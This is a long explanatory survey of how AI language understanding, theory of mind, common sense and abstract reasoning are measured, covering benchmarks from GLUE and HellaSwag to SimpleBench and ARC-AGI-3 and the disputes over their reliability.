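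*The Dangers of Underclaiming* also notes that the argument alone yields no predictions about tasks that take place entirely in language. Bender and Koller could therefore still deny that a text-only model understood anything, even if it passed every written test. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

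### GLUE and SuperGLUE

For several years, researchers measured progress in sentence-level understanding mainly with two collections of tasks. GLUE, which Alex Wang and colleagues released in 2018, had nine tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. People averaged about 87 points, and models passed that score in about a year. SuperGLUE replaced it in 2019 with eight harder tasks. The best model at its launch scored nearly 20 points below the human average of 89.8, but Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 in January 2021.

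These systems had trained on thousands of examples of most tasks, while the people had seen only brief instructions and some practice items. Some of the datasets also contained cues that gave the answers away. Passing SuperGLUE was therefore weak evidence that a model could understand a simple sentence unlike its training examples.

### A dispute over forty simple questions

Dentella, Günther and colleagues wrote 40 questions about who did what to whom for *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023). The sentences use first names and common verbs such as "hug" and "cook", with no pronouns or negation. In one item, the text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. In another, Steve hugged Molly and Molly kissed Donna, and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly (the expected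 answer is no).

Dentella and colleagues asked seven models each question six times, three times with no length limit and three times for a one-word answer. They also had 400 people each answer half of the questions, three times each. Overall, the models did no better than chance, and they often changed their answers when asked again. GPT-4 did best with 83%, while Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%. People got about 90%, and 51 of them made no mistakes. One text said that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, but Google's Gemini replied that nobody could know whether Franck had been read to. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

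Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, argue that the study overrated the people and underrated the models. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half could see the text while answering, and the other half saw the question only after the text was removed, a setup Rakshit and colleagues consider closer to ordinary comprehension. They also tested two newer models.

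| Who answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People, original study | about 90 |
| People, 2026, text visible | 85.2 |
| People, 2026, text gone | 73.0 |
| GPT-4, original study | 83 |
| o1-mini and GPT-5, tested December 2025 | 100 |

Rakshit and colleagues think the human score dropped from 90% to 85.2% because the original study counted two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red. Dentella and colleagues write that they left the checks out. Counting them wouldn't explain the whole drop anyway. If 5% of the questions were so easy that everyone got them right, 85.2% would rise only to about 86%. The drop probably reflects differences between the two groups of participants.

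The criticism of the questions themselves is stronger. Forty percent of them are about an action that people usually return, such as a kiss, a hug or a greeting. Someone who reads that Molly kissed Donna may well assume that Donna kissed her back, but this is wrong according to the answer key. People and the weakest models both made more errors on these questions.

The marking was also unreliable. Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to check the marks on the models' 840 longer replies, and overturned a mark if at least 80% of the checkers disagreed with it. This turned 191 wrong answers into right ones and 54 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of about 16 percentage points. In one reply originally marked wrong, Falcon said that Molly had laughed at Andrew, which is what the text says. Llama 2 also gave the correct word, "yes" or "no", a higher probability than the incorrect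 one on every question. This suggests it had the information, though a user would see only its written answers.

Both sides have a point about 2023. The models could consult the whole text, so they should be compared with people who could too, and those people still outperformed all seven original models. But the marking and the answer key caused part of the original gap, and GPT-5's perfect score shows that a language model can do this.

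Several of the same researchers had already disagreed about grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada had asked models whether 80 sentences were grammatical and found that the models tended to say yes. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, instead compared the probabilities that models assigned to paired sentences and found good agreement with people. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that choosing the better of two sentences is a different task from judging one. In a follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, GPT-4 averaged 80.3% accuracy and people 76.1%. GPT-4 did better than people on grammatical sentences and worse on ungrammatical ones, so some of the bias towards "yes" may have remained.

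### Following a whole novel

A reader of a novel has to connect events that may be hundreds of pages apart, and Gary Marcus has proposed testing AI on this skill. Many older tests of long texts check only whether a model can find an odd sentence hidden in a long document. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test called NoCha. People who had read a recent novel wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. The model receives the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would solve 25% of pairs.

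An example on the NoCha website comes from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character called Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She can't because the "key" is really a cure for a poison. A search for sentences about Nusis and the key might not reveal that.

NoCha has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, which average nearly 100,000 words. Readers judged that, in a sample of 121 pairs, 12% needed only one or two sentences of the book, 40% a longer passage and 48% the whole book. GPT-4o did best, solving 55.8% of the pairs it attempted. All the open-weight models scored below chance. On average, the better models solved 59.8% of the pairs that depended on a sentence or two and 41.6% of those that depended on the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo solved 40.2% of the NoCha pairs, though it scored 100% on a test of finding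 a hidden sentence.

Karpinska and colleagues give human accuracy as 97.4%, but this figure is for single claims, where new readers agreed with the original label on 148 of 152. If those claims formed 76 pairs, people would have solved 72 to 74 of them, or 95% to 97%. By either measure, people did much better than the models.

Models have improved a lot since 2024. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) tests them on cases from a detective board game, in which players work out what happened from written evidence. In early 2025, the best models scored in the bottom quarter of a group of computer science students from a leading university. Nine months later, the best models were level with the top 14%. The paper predicted that the best models would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026. But models still did worse when the evidence was spread over longer texts, even though these texts were far shorter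 than the models' input limit.

*Narrative World Model* (2026) separates finding the right part of a story from understanding it. When given the right chapter, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 175 of 176 questions about long works of fiction. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them correctly, though it had also been used to check the questions. When a standard search program chose the passages, both models answered only 17.6% correctly. The best system for storing and looking up facts about the story raised this to 84.1% for Gemini and 89.8% for Claude. The near-perfect scores show that the models could understand a chapter, but not that they can combine clues from a whole book, since one chapter was usually enough to answer a question.

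*PRELUDE* (2025) tests that more directly. The model has to judge whether an invented backstory for a character fits the original novel. Some contradictions are easy to find, such as a backstory in which Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, is born in London, when the novel gives his birthplace as Cambridge. Others depend on what is absent from the whole book. Faria, the old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, never shows expertise in medicine, but no single passage states this.

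A model may be able to answer questions about a famous novel because it learned the plot from summaries. *SagaScale* (2026) checks for this by also asking its questions without supplying the book. NoCha avoided the problem by using mostly novels from 2023 and 2024, but a model trained in 2026 may have seen reviews of those too.

Fiction.liveBench also tests the effect of length on its own. According to the research group Epoch AI's website, it asks 36 questions about 30 stories from a writing site. Each story comes in several versions, from a very short summary to the full text, all with the details needed for the answer. If a model answers correctly from the summary but not from the full story, the question itself wasn't too hard for it. Many of the questions are about what a character knows or believes at a given point.

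### False beliefs

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In the best-known test, from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983, children hear about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The children then say where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds usually choose the cupboard where the chocolate is now, while most children from about four or five choose the one where Maxi left it.

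The test works because Maxi's belief is false. If his mother had left the chocolate alone, a child could answer correctly by knowing where it was, without thinking about Maxi.

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. Within weeks, another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, showed that small changes to the stories could make the model fail. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly answers that she expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered "chocolate", although Sam could see the popcorn. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read the label or when a friend she trusted had told her what was in the bag.

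The changes were small, but each reversed the right answer, much as the special word does in a Winograd schema. If a model had learned only that characters in such stories believe the label, it would pass the original test and fail the altered ones.

Kosinski's 2024 version of the study included this kind of check. Each of its 40 tasks had eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task. GPT-3.5 now solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. The new rule was so strict that a model with a 90% chance of getting each prompt right, independently of the others, would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the tasks. So GPT-3.5's score is compatible with getting most prompts right, and GPT-4 must have made very few mistakes.

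SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, tests whether models can tell what a character in a story knows and predict what the character will do. In one story, Mary takes a can of crisps to the supermarket checkout, and the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o could tell whether a character knew of the problem about 96% of the time. But it was right only about half the time on what the character would do next, such as pay for the crisps or report the mould. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in writing before it answers, got about 84% of these predictions right, so models were already improving at this in 2024.

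### What speakers leave unsaid

Models can also lose points by answering too cautiously. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on several tests of theory of mind. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints, but poorly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In a typical story, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that there wasn't enough information to tell. When the researchers asked instead whether the visitor more likely knew or didn't know, it did very well. GPT-4 had apparently inferred what the visitor believed but avoided giving a definite answer.

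The same caution may explain much of a more recent result. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and 313 people on sentences with "if" in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one example, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50, and the lawn has not been mowed. Strictly speaking, Mary hasn't said what happens in that case, but most people take her to mean that Paul gets nothing. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" works differently, because the pizza is presumably there even if John isn't hungry.

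People gave the expected answer about 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn, and 57% of the time for those like the one about the pizza. Most of the models applied one rule to both kinds. Eight of them, including Llama 3.3, read every "if" as "only if". This gave Llama 3.3 97% on the first kind but 17% on the second, where it denied that there was any pizza. Another twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the strict logical meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11% on the first kind and 3% on the second.

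Llama's mistake is a real failure to understand the speaker. The low scores of the second group are harder to interpret. The question began with "Based on what Mary says", so a reader could reasonably answer that she doesn't say whether Paul got any money, but the study marked this answer wrong. An earlier study by Dentella and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this one, did the opposite and marked it wrong to assume that Donna had kissed Molly back. GPT-5 scored perfectly on those questions and poorly on this one, as one would expect from a model that reads questions literally. On the pizza question, 43% of people's answers also differed from the expected one.

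Morosi and colleagues tested the models in October and November 2025 and gave them no instructions beyond the question. A question about what Mary probably meant, like the one Strachan and colleagues asked about the curtains, would show whether the models missed the implication or only declined to assume it.

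## Knowing what everyone knows

Speakers leave some things out because the listener can work out what they mean, but they leave out far more because everybody already knows it. If someone sticks a pin into a carrot, nobody adds that the hole is in the carrot and not in the pin. Davis and Marcus (2015) give this example in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, and also ask whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

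Common sense is the everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that nearly everyone shares, and the ability to draw obvious conclusions from it. Its limits are not settled. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Davis has described it as what a "typical seven-year-old child" should know, but many test questions assume knowledge specific to one culture. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) treats it as a broad body of background knowledge rather than a single skill.

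Here, a system has a fact if it answers correctly when asked about it directly. It may still fail to use the fact when a question doesn't mention it. For example, a chatbot may correctly say, when asked, that a car must be at the car wash to be cleaned, but still advise a customer to leave the car at home.

### McCarthy's advice taker

In 1959, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed using logic to give machines common sense. His program, the "advice taker", would store everyday facts as formulas and deduce new facts from them. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of the facts it already has and what people tell it.

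In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts with facts such as

at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county).

The program also has rules about travel. Roughly, a person can walk between any two points at home, and a person at the car can drive it between any two points in the county. The program uses these to deduce a plan to walk from the desk to the car and then drive to the airport.

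The program also has to know what each action changes and what it leaves alone. Driving to the airport moves the car, while walking to the mailbox doesn't, and neither moves the desk. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is the difficulty of expressing this in logic without a separate rule for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could require nearly 100,000 rules.

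Logicians later found compact ways around it for simple situations, in which one person acts, one thing happens at a time and every result is certain. Davis and Marcus count reasoning about actions among four areas of real progress, along with reasoning about categories, time, and whether one quantity rises or falls when another changes. But the theory did not extend far beyond such simple situations. For example, nobody could formalise how slicing off a finger while chopping a zucchini would affect a dinner meant to impress a partner's parents.

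### Cyc

Another approach was to write down the knowledge first. In 1984, Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to build by hand something close to the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel had thought impossible. He planned to encode 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, plus everything a reader would already need to know to understand them. This background knowledge was the point of the project, since encyclopedias leave out facts such as that people are awake when they give speeches.

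Lenat expected the work to take ten years. According to Davis and Marcus, it was still under way after thirty, and the project had apparently dropped the goal of 400 articles early on. The public version of 2012 had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, mostly about which categories things belong to. A larger version for researchers had five million facts.

It is hard to tell how much common sense Cyc had, because its developers had published no systematic evaluation and very few examples of it drawing an everyday conclusion. Outside researchers who tried to use it found over 20,000 separate collections of facts, some nearly empty, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. Cyc had some successful applications, such as question answering and intelligence analysis, but Davis and Marcus judged that it had influenced AI research much less than Wikipedia had.

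### Why progress was slow

Davis and Marcus gave six reasons why common sense had remained difficult for AI despite all this work. Some applied mainly to systems that need a theory before they can start. Nobody had worked out what people know about social institutions, for example, or about everyday biology. Scenes that look simple can also be logically complicated. In *The Godfather*, a film producer wakes up to find his horse's severed head in his bed. To follow the scene, a viewer has to understand that Tom Hagen arranged this expecting the producer to realise that Hagen could just as easily have him killed. In 2015, such inferences were far beyond any AI system.

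Researchers still lack these theories, but language models learn from text without them. Gemini and Claude answered nearly every question about single chapters of long novels, so they can very probably now follow nested intentions.

The economic obstacle has gone too. A system with only a little common sense used to be worth almost nothing, and a complete one would have needed a huge investment before it made money. Language models were useful for other things at every stage of their development, and developers got common sense as a by-product.

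The remaining three reasons still hold in part, because they concern everyday life and not a particular technology:

- **Rare cases.** A robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but texts seldom mention this and the robot will seldom need to know it. There are vast numbers of such cases. Davis and Marcus expected rapid progress to a mediocre level and slow progress afterwards.
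- **Uncertain conclusions.** Most everyday conclusions are likely, not certain, and people drop them easily when something unusual turns up.
- **The right level of generality.** A rule about pins and carrots is too narrow to be much use. A rule that sharp objects make holes in whatever they enter is too broad, because water closes up again behind a pin.

Training on enormous amounts of text has made all three problems much less serious. But current models still fail some common-sense questions, often by applying a good rule to an unusual case it doesn't fit.

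### HellaSwag

In a 2023 survey, Davis counted 139 benchmarks of common sense. Of these, 102 used text, and the rest used images, video or simulated environments. Many had poor-quality items, and large parts of common sense had no test. He concluded that nobody had a reliable way to measure how much common sense AI systems had.

HellaSwag, released by Rowan Zellers and colleagues in 2019, is one of the most widely used tests of common sense. Each item gives the start of a passage from a video description or how-to article, and four possible endings. In one, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. An early language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that fooled programs but not people. People scored about 95%, and the best programs at the time scored under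 50%. In March 2023, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, which left almost no room for improvement.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a language model check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. The model found language errors in 31% of the beginnings and 24% of the right endings. In 8% of the questions, more than one ending was correct. In 85%, at least one wrong ending was absurd on its own, such as advice to improve a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

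A model can rule out an ending like that without knowing how the text began. Chizhov and colleagues therefore removed the beginnings, and on average about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. The result was similar when they replaced the beginnings with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text. All ten models in one comparison answered 18% of the questions correctly without the beginnings.

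An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the text, since the endings alone may favor the same answer as the full text. Some of the unchanged answers were also wrong. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5 32B got 84% of the questions right with the beginnings and 62% without them, where guessing would get 25%. So the model used the text, but most of its lead over guessing came from the endings alone. WinoGrande, whose answers are single words, has less of this problem. Another model scored no better than chance on it without the sentence.

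Removing the faulty items doesn't necessarily make such a benchmark more informative. Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and two other benchmarks, on repaired versions of all four, and on eight tasks that should also need common sense. They checked whether the benchmark scores helped predict results on the eight tasks, after accounting for a model's size and its scores on unrelated tests. The scores consistently helped predict results on tasks about false beliefs and about whether events in a story are physically possible, but hardly helped with sarcasm. The repaired versions predicted no better than the originals. Several of the eight tasks had 100 questions or fewer, so the study could have missed weaker relationships.

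### Should I walk or drive?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later test of 53 models in which only five consistently gave the correct answer, which is to drive.

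Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, collected 100 questions of this general kind in 20 categories. In one, a customer has to return a rental car to an agency just across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. To return the car, the customer has to get it to the agency.
2. The car isn't there yet.
3. Walking takes the customer to the agency but leaves the car where it is.
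4. Driving takes both of them there, so the customer should drive.

The question gives the goal and the distance but leaves out step 3, which decides the answer and is the sort of fact that McCarthy and Hayes had trouble writing down. The distance suggests a rule of thumb, that people should walk when a place is close. This rule works for almost every errand because usually only the person has to get there, but it fails here because the vehicle has to get there too.

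The best of Tang's eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 39.7%. Questions like the one about the rental car were among the hardest, with an average accuracy of 40%. Extended reasoning added only about three points for the two models that Tang tested with and without it. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning had the highest score in Chinese, 83.3%.

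Tang describes ten runs per question but reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The results fit three, because one category score changed by 26.7 points, which is 4 answers out of 15 but not a whole number out of 50. Each category score for a model therefore rests on about 15 answers to five questions. Tang also had no formal human baseline. Every model got the same three questions wrong in every run, and without human answers it is hard to know whether those questions are difficult or faulty.

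### Having the fact without using it

Tang thinks the models know that a car has to be present but fail to apply this knowledge. The car-wash case provides good evidence for this. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the question with instructions for structured reasoning. It recommended driving in all 100 trials and mentioned each time that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials with one version and in none of 20 with another. The model was the same throughout, so it had this knowledge even when it recommended walking.

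*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that hide something impossible among numbers and practical details, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues picked requests that another model had failed on, so the results don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

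GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the problem but went ahead in 44% of cases. Wu and colleagues found that models could often state the missing fact when asked about it without the distracting details, and concluded that the models have the knowledge but suppress it. But they ran this check only on cases where the model had already identified the problem, so it is weak evidence about the rest. In 29% of cases GLM-5.1 raised no objection, possibly because it lacked the fact.

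A right answer can also be misleading. A model that always recommends driving will get the car wash right without considering where the car is. Li and colleagues therefore compare two versions of each question, such as going to the car wash to wash the car and going there to buy a gift card. If A is how often a model picks the more demanding option when it is necessary, and R is how often it picks that option when it isn't, then its score is

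S = A − R.

A model that always says "drive" has A = 1 and R = 1, so it scores 0. On 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 got every necessary case right but picked the demanding option in 18% of the unnecessary ones, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 (0.92 − 0.31). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88 and people scored 0.87, though the human score is somewhat inflated because the same people's answers were also used to select the pairs.

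Li and colleagues also varied the distance for seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. Six of them gave walking a higher probability than driving when the car wash was 100 metres away. As the distance grew, the probabilities shifted towards driving much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, and driving became the more likely answer at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. At longer distances the models gave the right answer, but largely because the car wash was far away.

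All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and such mistakes in plain text may have become rarer since. In the November study by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers to elementary questions were failures of visual perception.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench, which two independent researchers released in 2024, also tests whether a model notices what a question leaves out. In one published question, a woman puts ice cubes into a pan where an egg is frying. She adds four in the first minute, five in the second, some in the third and none in the fourth, for an average of five a minute. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? She has added 20 cubes in total, 11 of them in the third minute, but the right answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan.

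According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Guessing would score about 17%. GPT-4o mini scored only 10.7% on a November 2025 leaderboard, so it must have been drawn to the wrong options. Newer models do far better. The September scores come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, and the June scores come from a newsletter by Doroshenko.

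| Model | Date of score | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | by June 2026 | 79.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6 |
| People | 2024 | 83.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6 |

The introduction to *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, the project's own page, reports that people score higher than every model tested, but the best model score it cites is Claude Fable 5's 81.9%, and two of the September scores are above the human figure.

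Whether Claude Fable 5.1 is really ahead depends on how accurate the human score is. Tabbit reports that nine people each answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers. If these were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The usual 95% range is about twice that in each direction, so the true figure for people like these could be anywhere from about 79% to 89%. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is well within that margin.

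The uncertainty is probably larger, because answers from the same person are not independent. If people's true abilities varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for nine people would be about 8 points instead of 5. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Out of 225 answers, 188 correct answers would give 83.6% and 189 would give 84.0%, so perhaps not everyone answered exactly 25 questions. In a passage quoted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the two researchers acknowledged that they couldn't afford enough volunteers for a statistically robust average.

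People gave 225 answers to the 213 questions, so most questions had only one human answer. When that answer was wrong, nobody could tell whether the person had made a mistake or the question was unclear. The rise from 41.7% to 86.6% is many times larger than the margin of error, so these problems do not cast doubt on it. But SimpleBench cannot show whether the best models are now better or slightly worse than people at such questions.

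The standard prompt, which Epoch AI reproduces, also helps the models by instructing them to pick "the most realistic answer". In the frying pan question, that is a hint to think about the ice before doing the sum. Someone asking a chatbot for everyday advice would be unlikely to include such a hint.

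## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle

SimpleBench and most other tests of common sense reward a system for what it already knows. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring how well a system learns something new. He treated general intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills rather than a broad set of existing ones. The paper introduced a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is now called ARC-AGI and has had three versions.

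### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by writing the knowledge into a program by hand or by training the program on practically unlimited examples. Either way, most of the intelligence involved was the developers'. In Chollet's view, a system is more intelligent the less knowledge it has to start with, and the less practice it needs, to become good at a task nobody prepared it for.

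Slightly simplified, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × Σ p(C) × G / (K + E) ],

where w is the value someone places on the task. The sum runs over the possible courses of training C, each weighted by its probability p(C). The main terms are these:

- G, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training does not give away.
- K, the prior knowledge, is the share of the solution that the system had before training.
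- E, the experience, is the share of the solution that the system gets from training.

Suppose a new task has G = 0.6, and two systems each get 0.3 of the solution from practice. The first started with 0.1 of the solution, so its result is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second started with 0.7, so its result is 0.6/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.6, even though both end up equally good at the task.

Chollet defined these shares by the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. No general method can find that program, so nobody can calculate a system's intelligence this way. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. It has no term for computing power, time or energy.

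Chollet's measure of intelligence has prior knowledge in the denominator, so a fair comparison between people and machines has to control for it. But nobody can measure how much of a solution a person or a language model already has. Chollet therefore designed the puzzles to require only core knowledge, the concepts that psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke think people have from infancy. It includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and stay in one piece and that some things act with a purpose. Speaking English or having read an encyclopedia should give no advantage. Chollet controlled for experience by giving each puzzle its own rule and only a few examples of it.

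### From Bongard problems to coloured grids

The best-known forerunner of these puzzles is a set of 100 problems that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1967. Each has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find what distinguishes the two groups. In an easy one, the shapes on the left are large and those on the right are small. In a harder one, every picture on the left has a triangle above a circle, while on the right the circle is on top. Douglas Hofstadter made the problems widely known in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

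The answer to a Bongard problem is a description, so somebody has to judge whether it is right. In Chollet's puzzles, the solver applies the rule instead. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw what the rule makes of it. Here is a made-up puzzle of this kind:

1. The first example shows a closed green ring and a bent green line on a black background. The second grid is the same, except that the inside of the ring is yellow.
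2. The next example shows a large green ring, a small green ring and a third ring with one cell missing. In the second grid, the two closed rings are yellow inside and the broken one is still black.
3. The new grid shows a green spiral, a closed ring and a square with a gap in one corner.

The solver first has to see the green cells as whole shapes. The first example fits several rules, such as "fill the biggest shape" or "put yellow on the left". The next example narrows these to "fill every area that green completely surrounds". So in the new grid, only the inside of the ring should turn yellow.

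Most people would see this within seconds. A program is very unlikely to guess the answer, because every cell must be correct and a 10 by 10 grid with ten possible colours allows 10¹⁰⁰ answers.

### The first two versions

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years as a test. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered the first competition in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Larger language models brought little improvement, and in March 2026 models that answered without reasoning first still did poorly.

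Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop first ran the competition through their ARC Prize Foundation in 2024. The best score that year rose to 53.5%, thanks to test-time training, in which a program adjusts a neural network on a puzzle's own examples before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles still used grids, but they combined several rules or used a shape as a symbol for what to do elsewhere. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 people tried each puzzle and that all the puzzles were solvable without training. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. The best commercial model scored 37.6% (ARC Prize,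 2025).

Commercial models caught up within months. When the third version of ARC-AGI came out in March 2026, The Decoder, an AI news site, was calling the first two effectively saturated. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers had trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not.

### Games without instructions

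ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

In the game cd82, one key turns a container, another pours or dips paint, and a small picture appears in the top left corner. The player has to discover by trial and error that the aim is to reproduce the picture, and that this requires turning the container the right way before using the paint. Unlike a grid puzzle, where the examples contain all the evidence, cd82 requires the player to decide what to try and to work out the goal.

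The designers used no letters, numbers, everyday pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs together. They also had programs press keys at random, up to a million times, to make sure that nobody could win by luck. The first level of each game is an exception because it is a lesson and meant to be easy.

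Ten members of the public then tried each game once, without instructions, at a test centre in San Francisco. A game was eligible only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in this sense, but it does not mean that a typical person would complete them all. For some games, eight of the ten players may have failed to complete every level.

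### The action-efficiency score

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, since a player who understands a game quickly wastes few moves. For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the AI took. The baseline is the median among the people who completed the level (the higher of the two middle values if their number is even). The formula for the level's score, as printed in the paper, is

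S = min(1.15, h/a)².

Later levels count for more. If a game has n levels and the AI completes the first k, its score for the game is

min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ).

The total score is the average over all games. In a made-up game with five levels, the numbers could look like this:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | h/a | Level score |
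|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | – | 0 |

On level 3, the AI was faster than the baseline, so the formula cuts the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it. The weighted sum is 1 + 0.50 + 3.97 + 1 + 0 = 6.47, and dividing by 15 gives 43.1%. The first part of the formula limits the score to 10/15 = 66.7%, so that a player can't make up for an unfinished level by being very fast on the others. The limit makes no difference here because the score is already below it.

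The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. The formula allows about 132% (1.15²), but the text gives the limit as 115%. With the 115% limit, the game above would score 39.7%.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only a quarter of the credit, because the ratio of human to model actions is squared. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so a completed level is worth at least (1/5)² = 4%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

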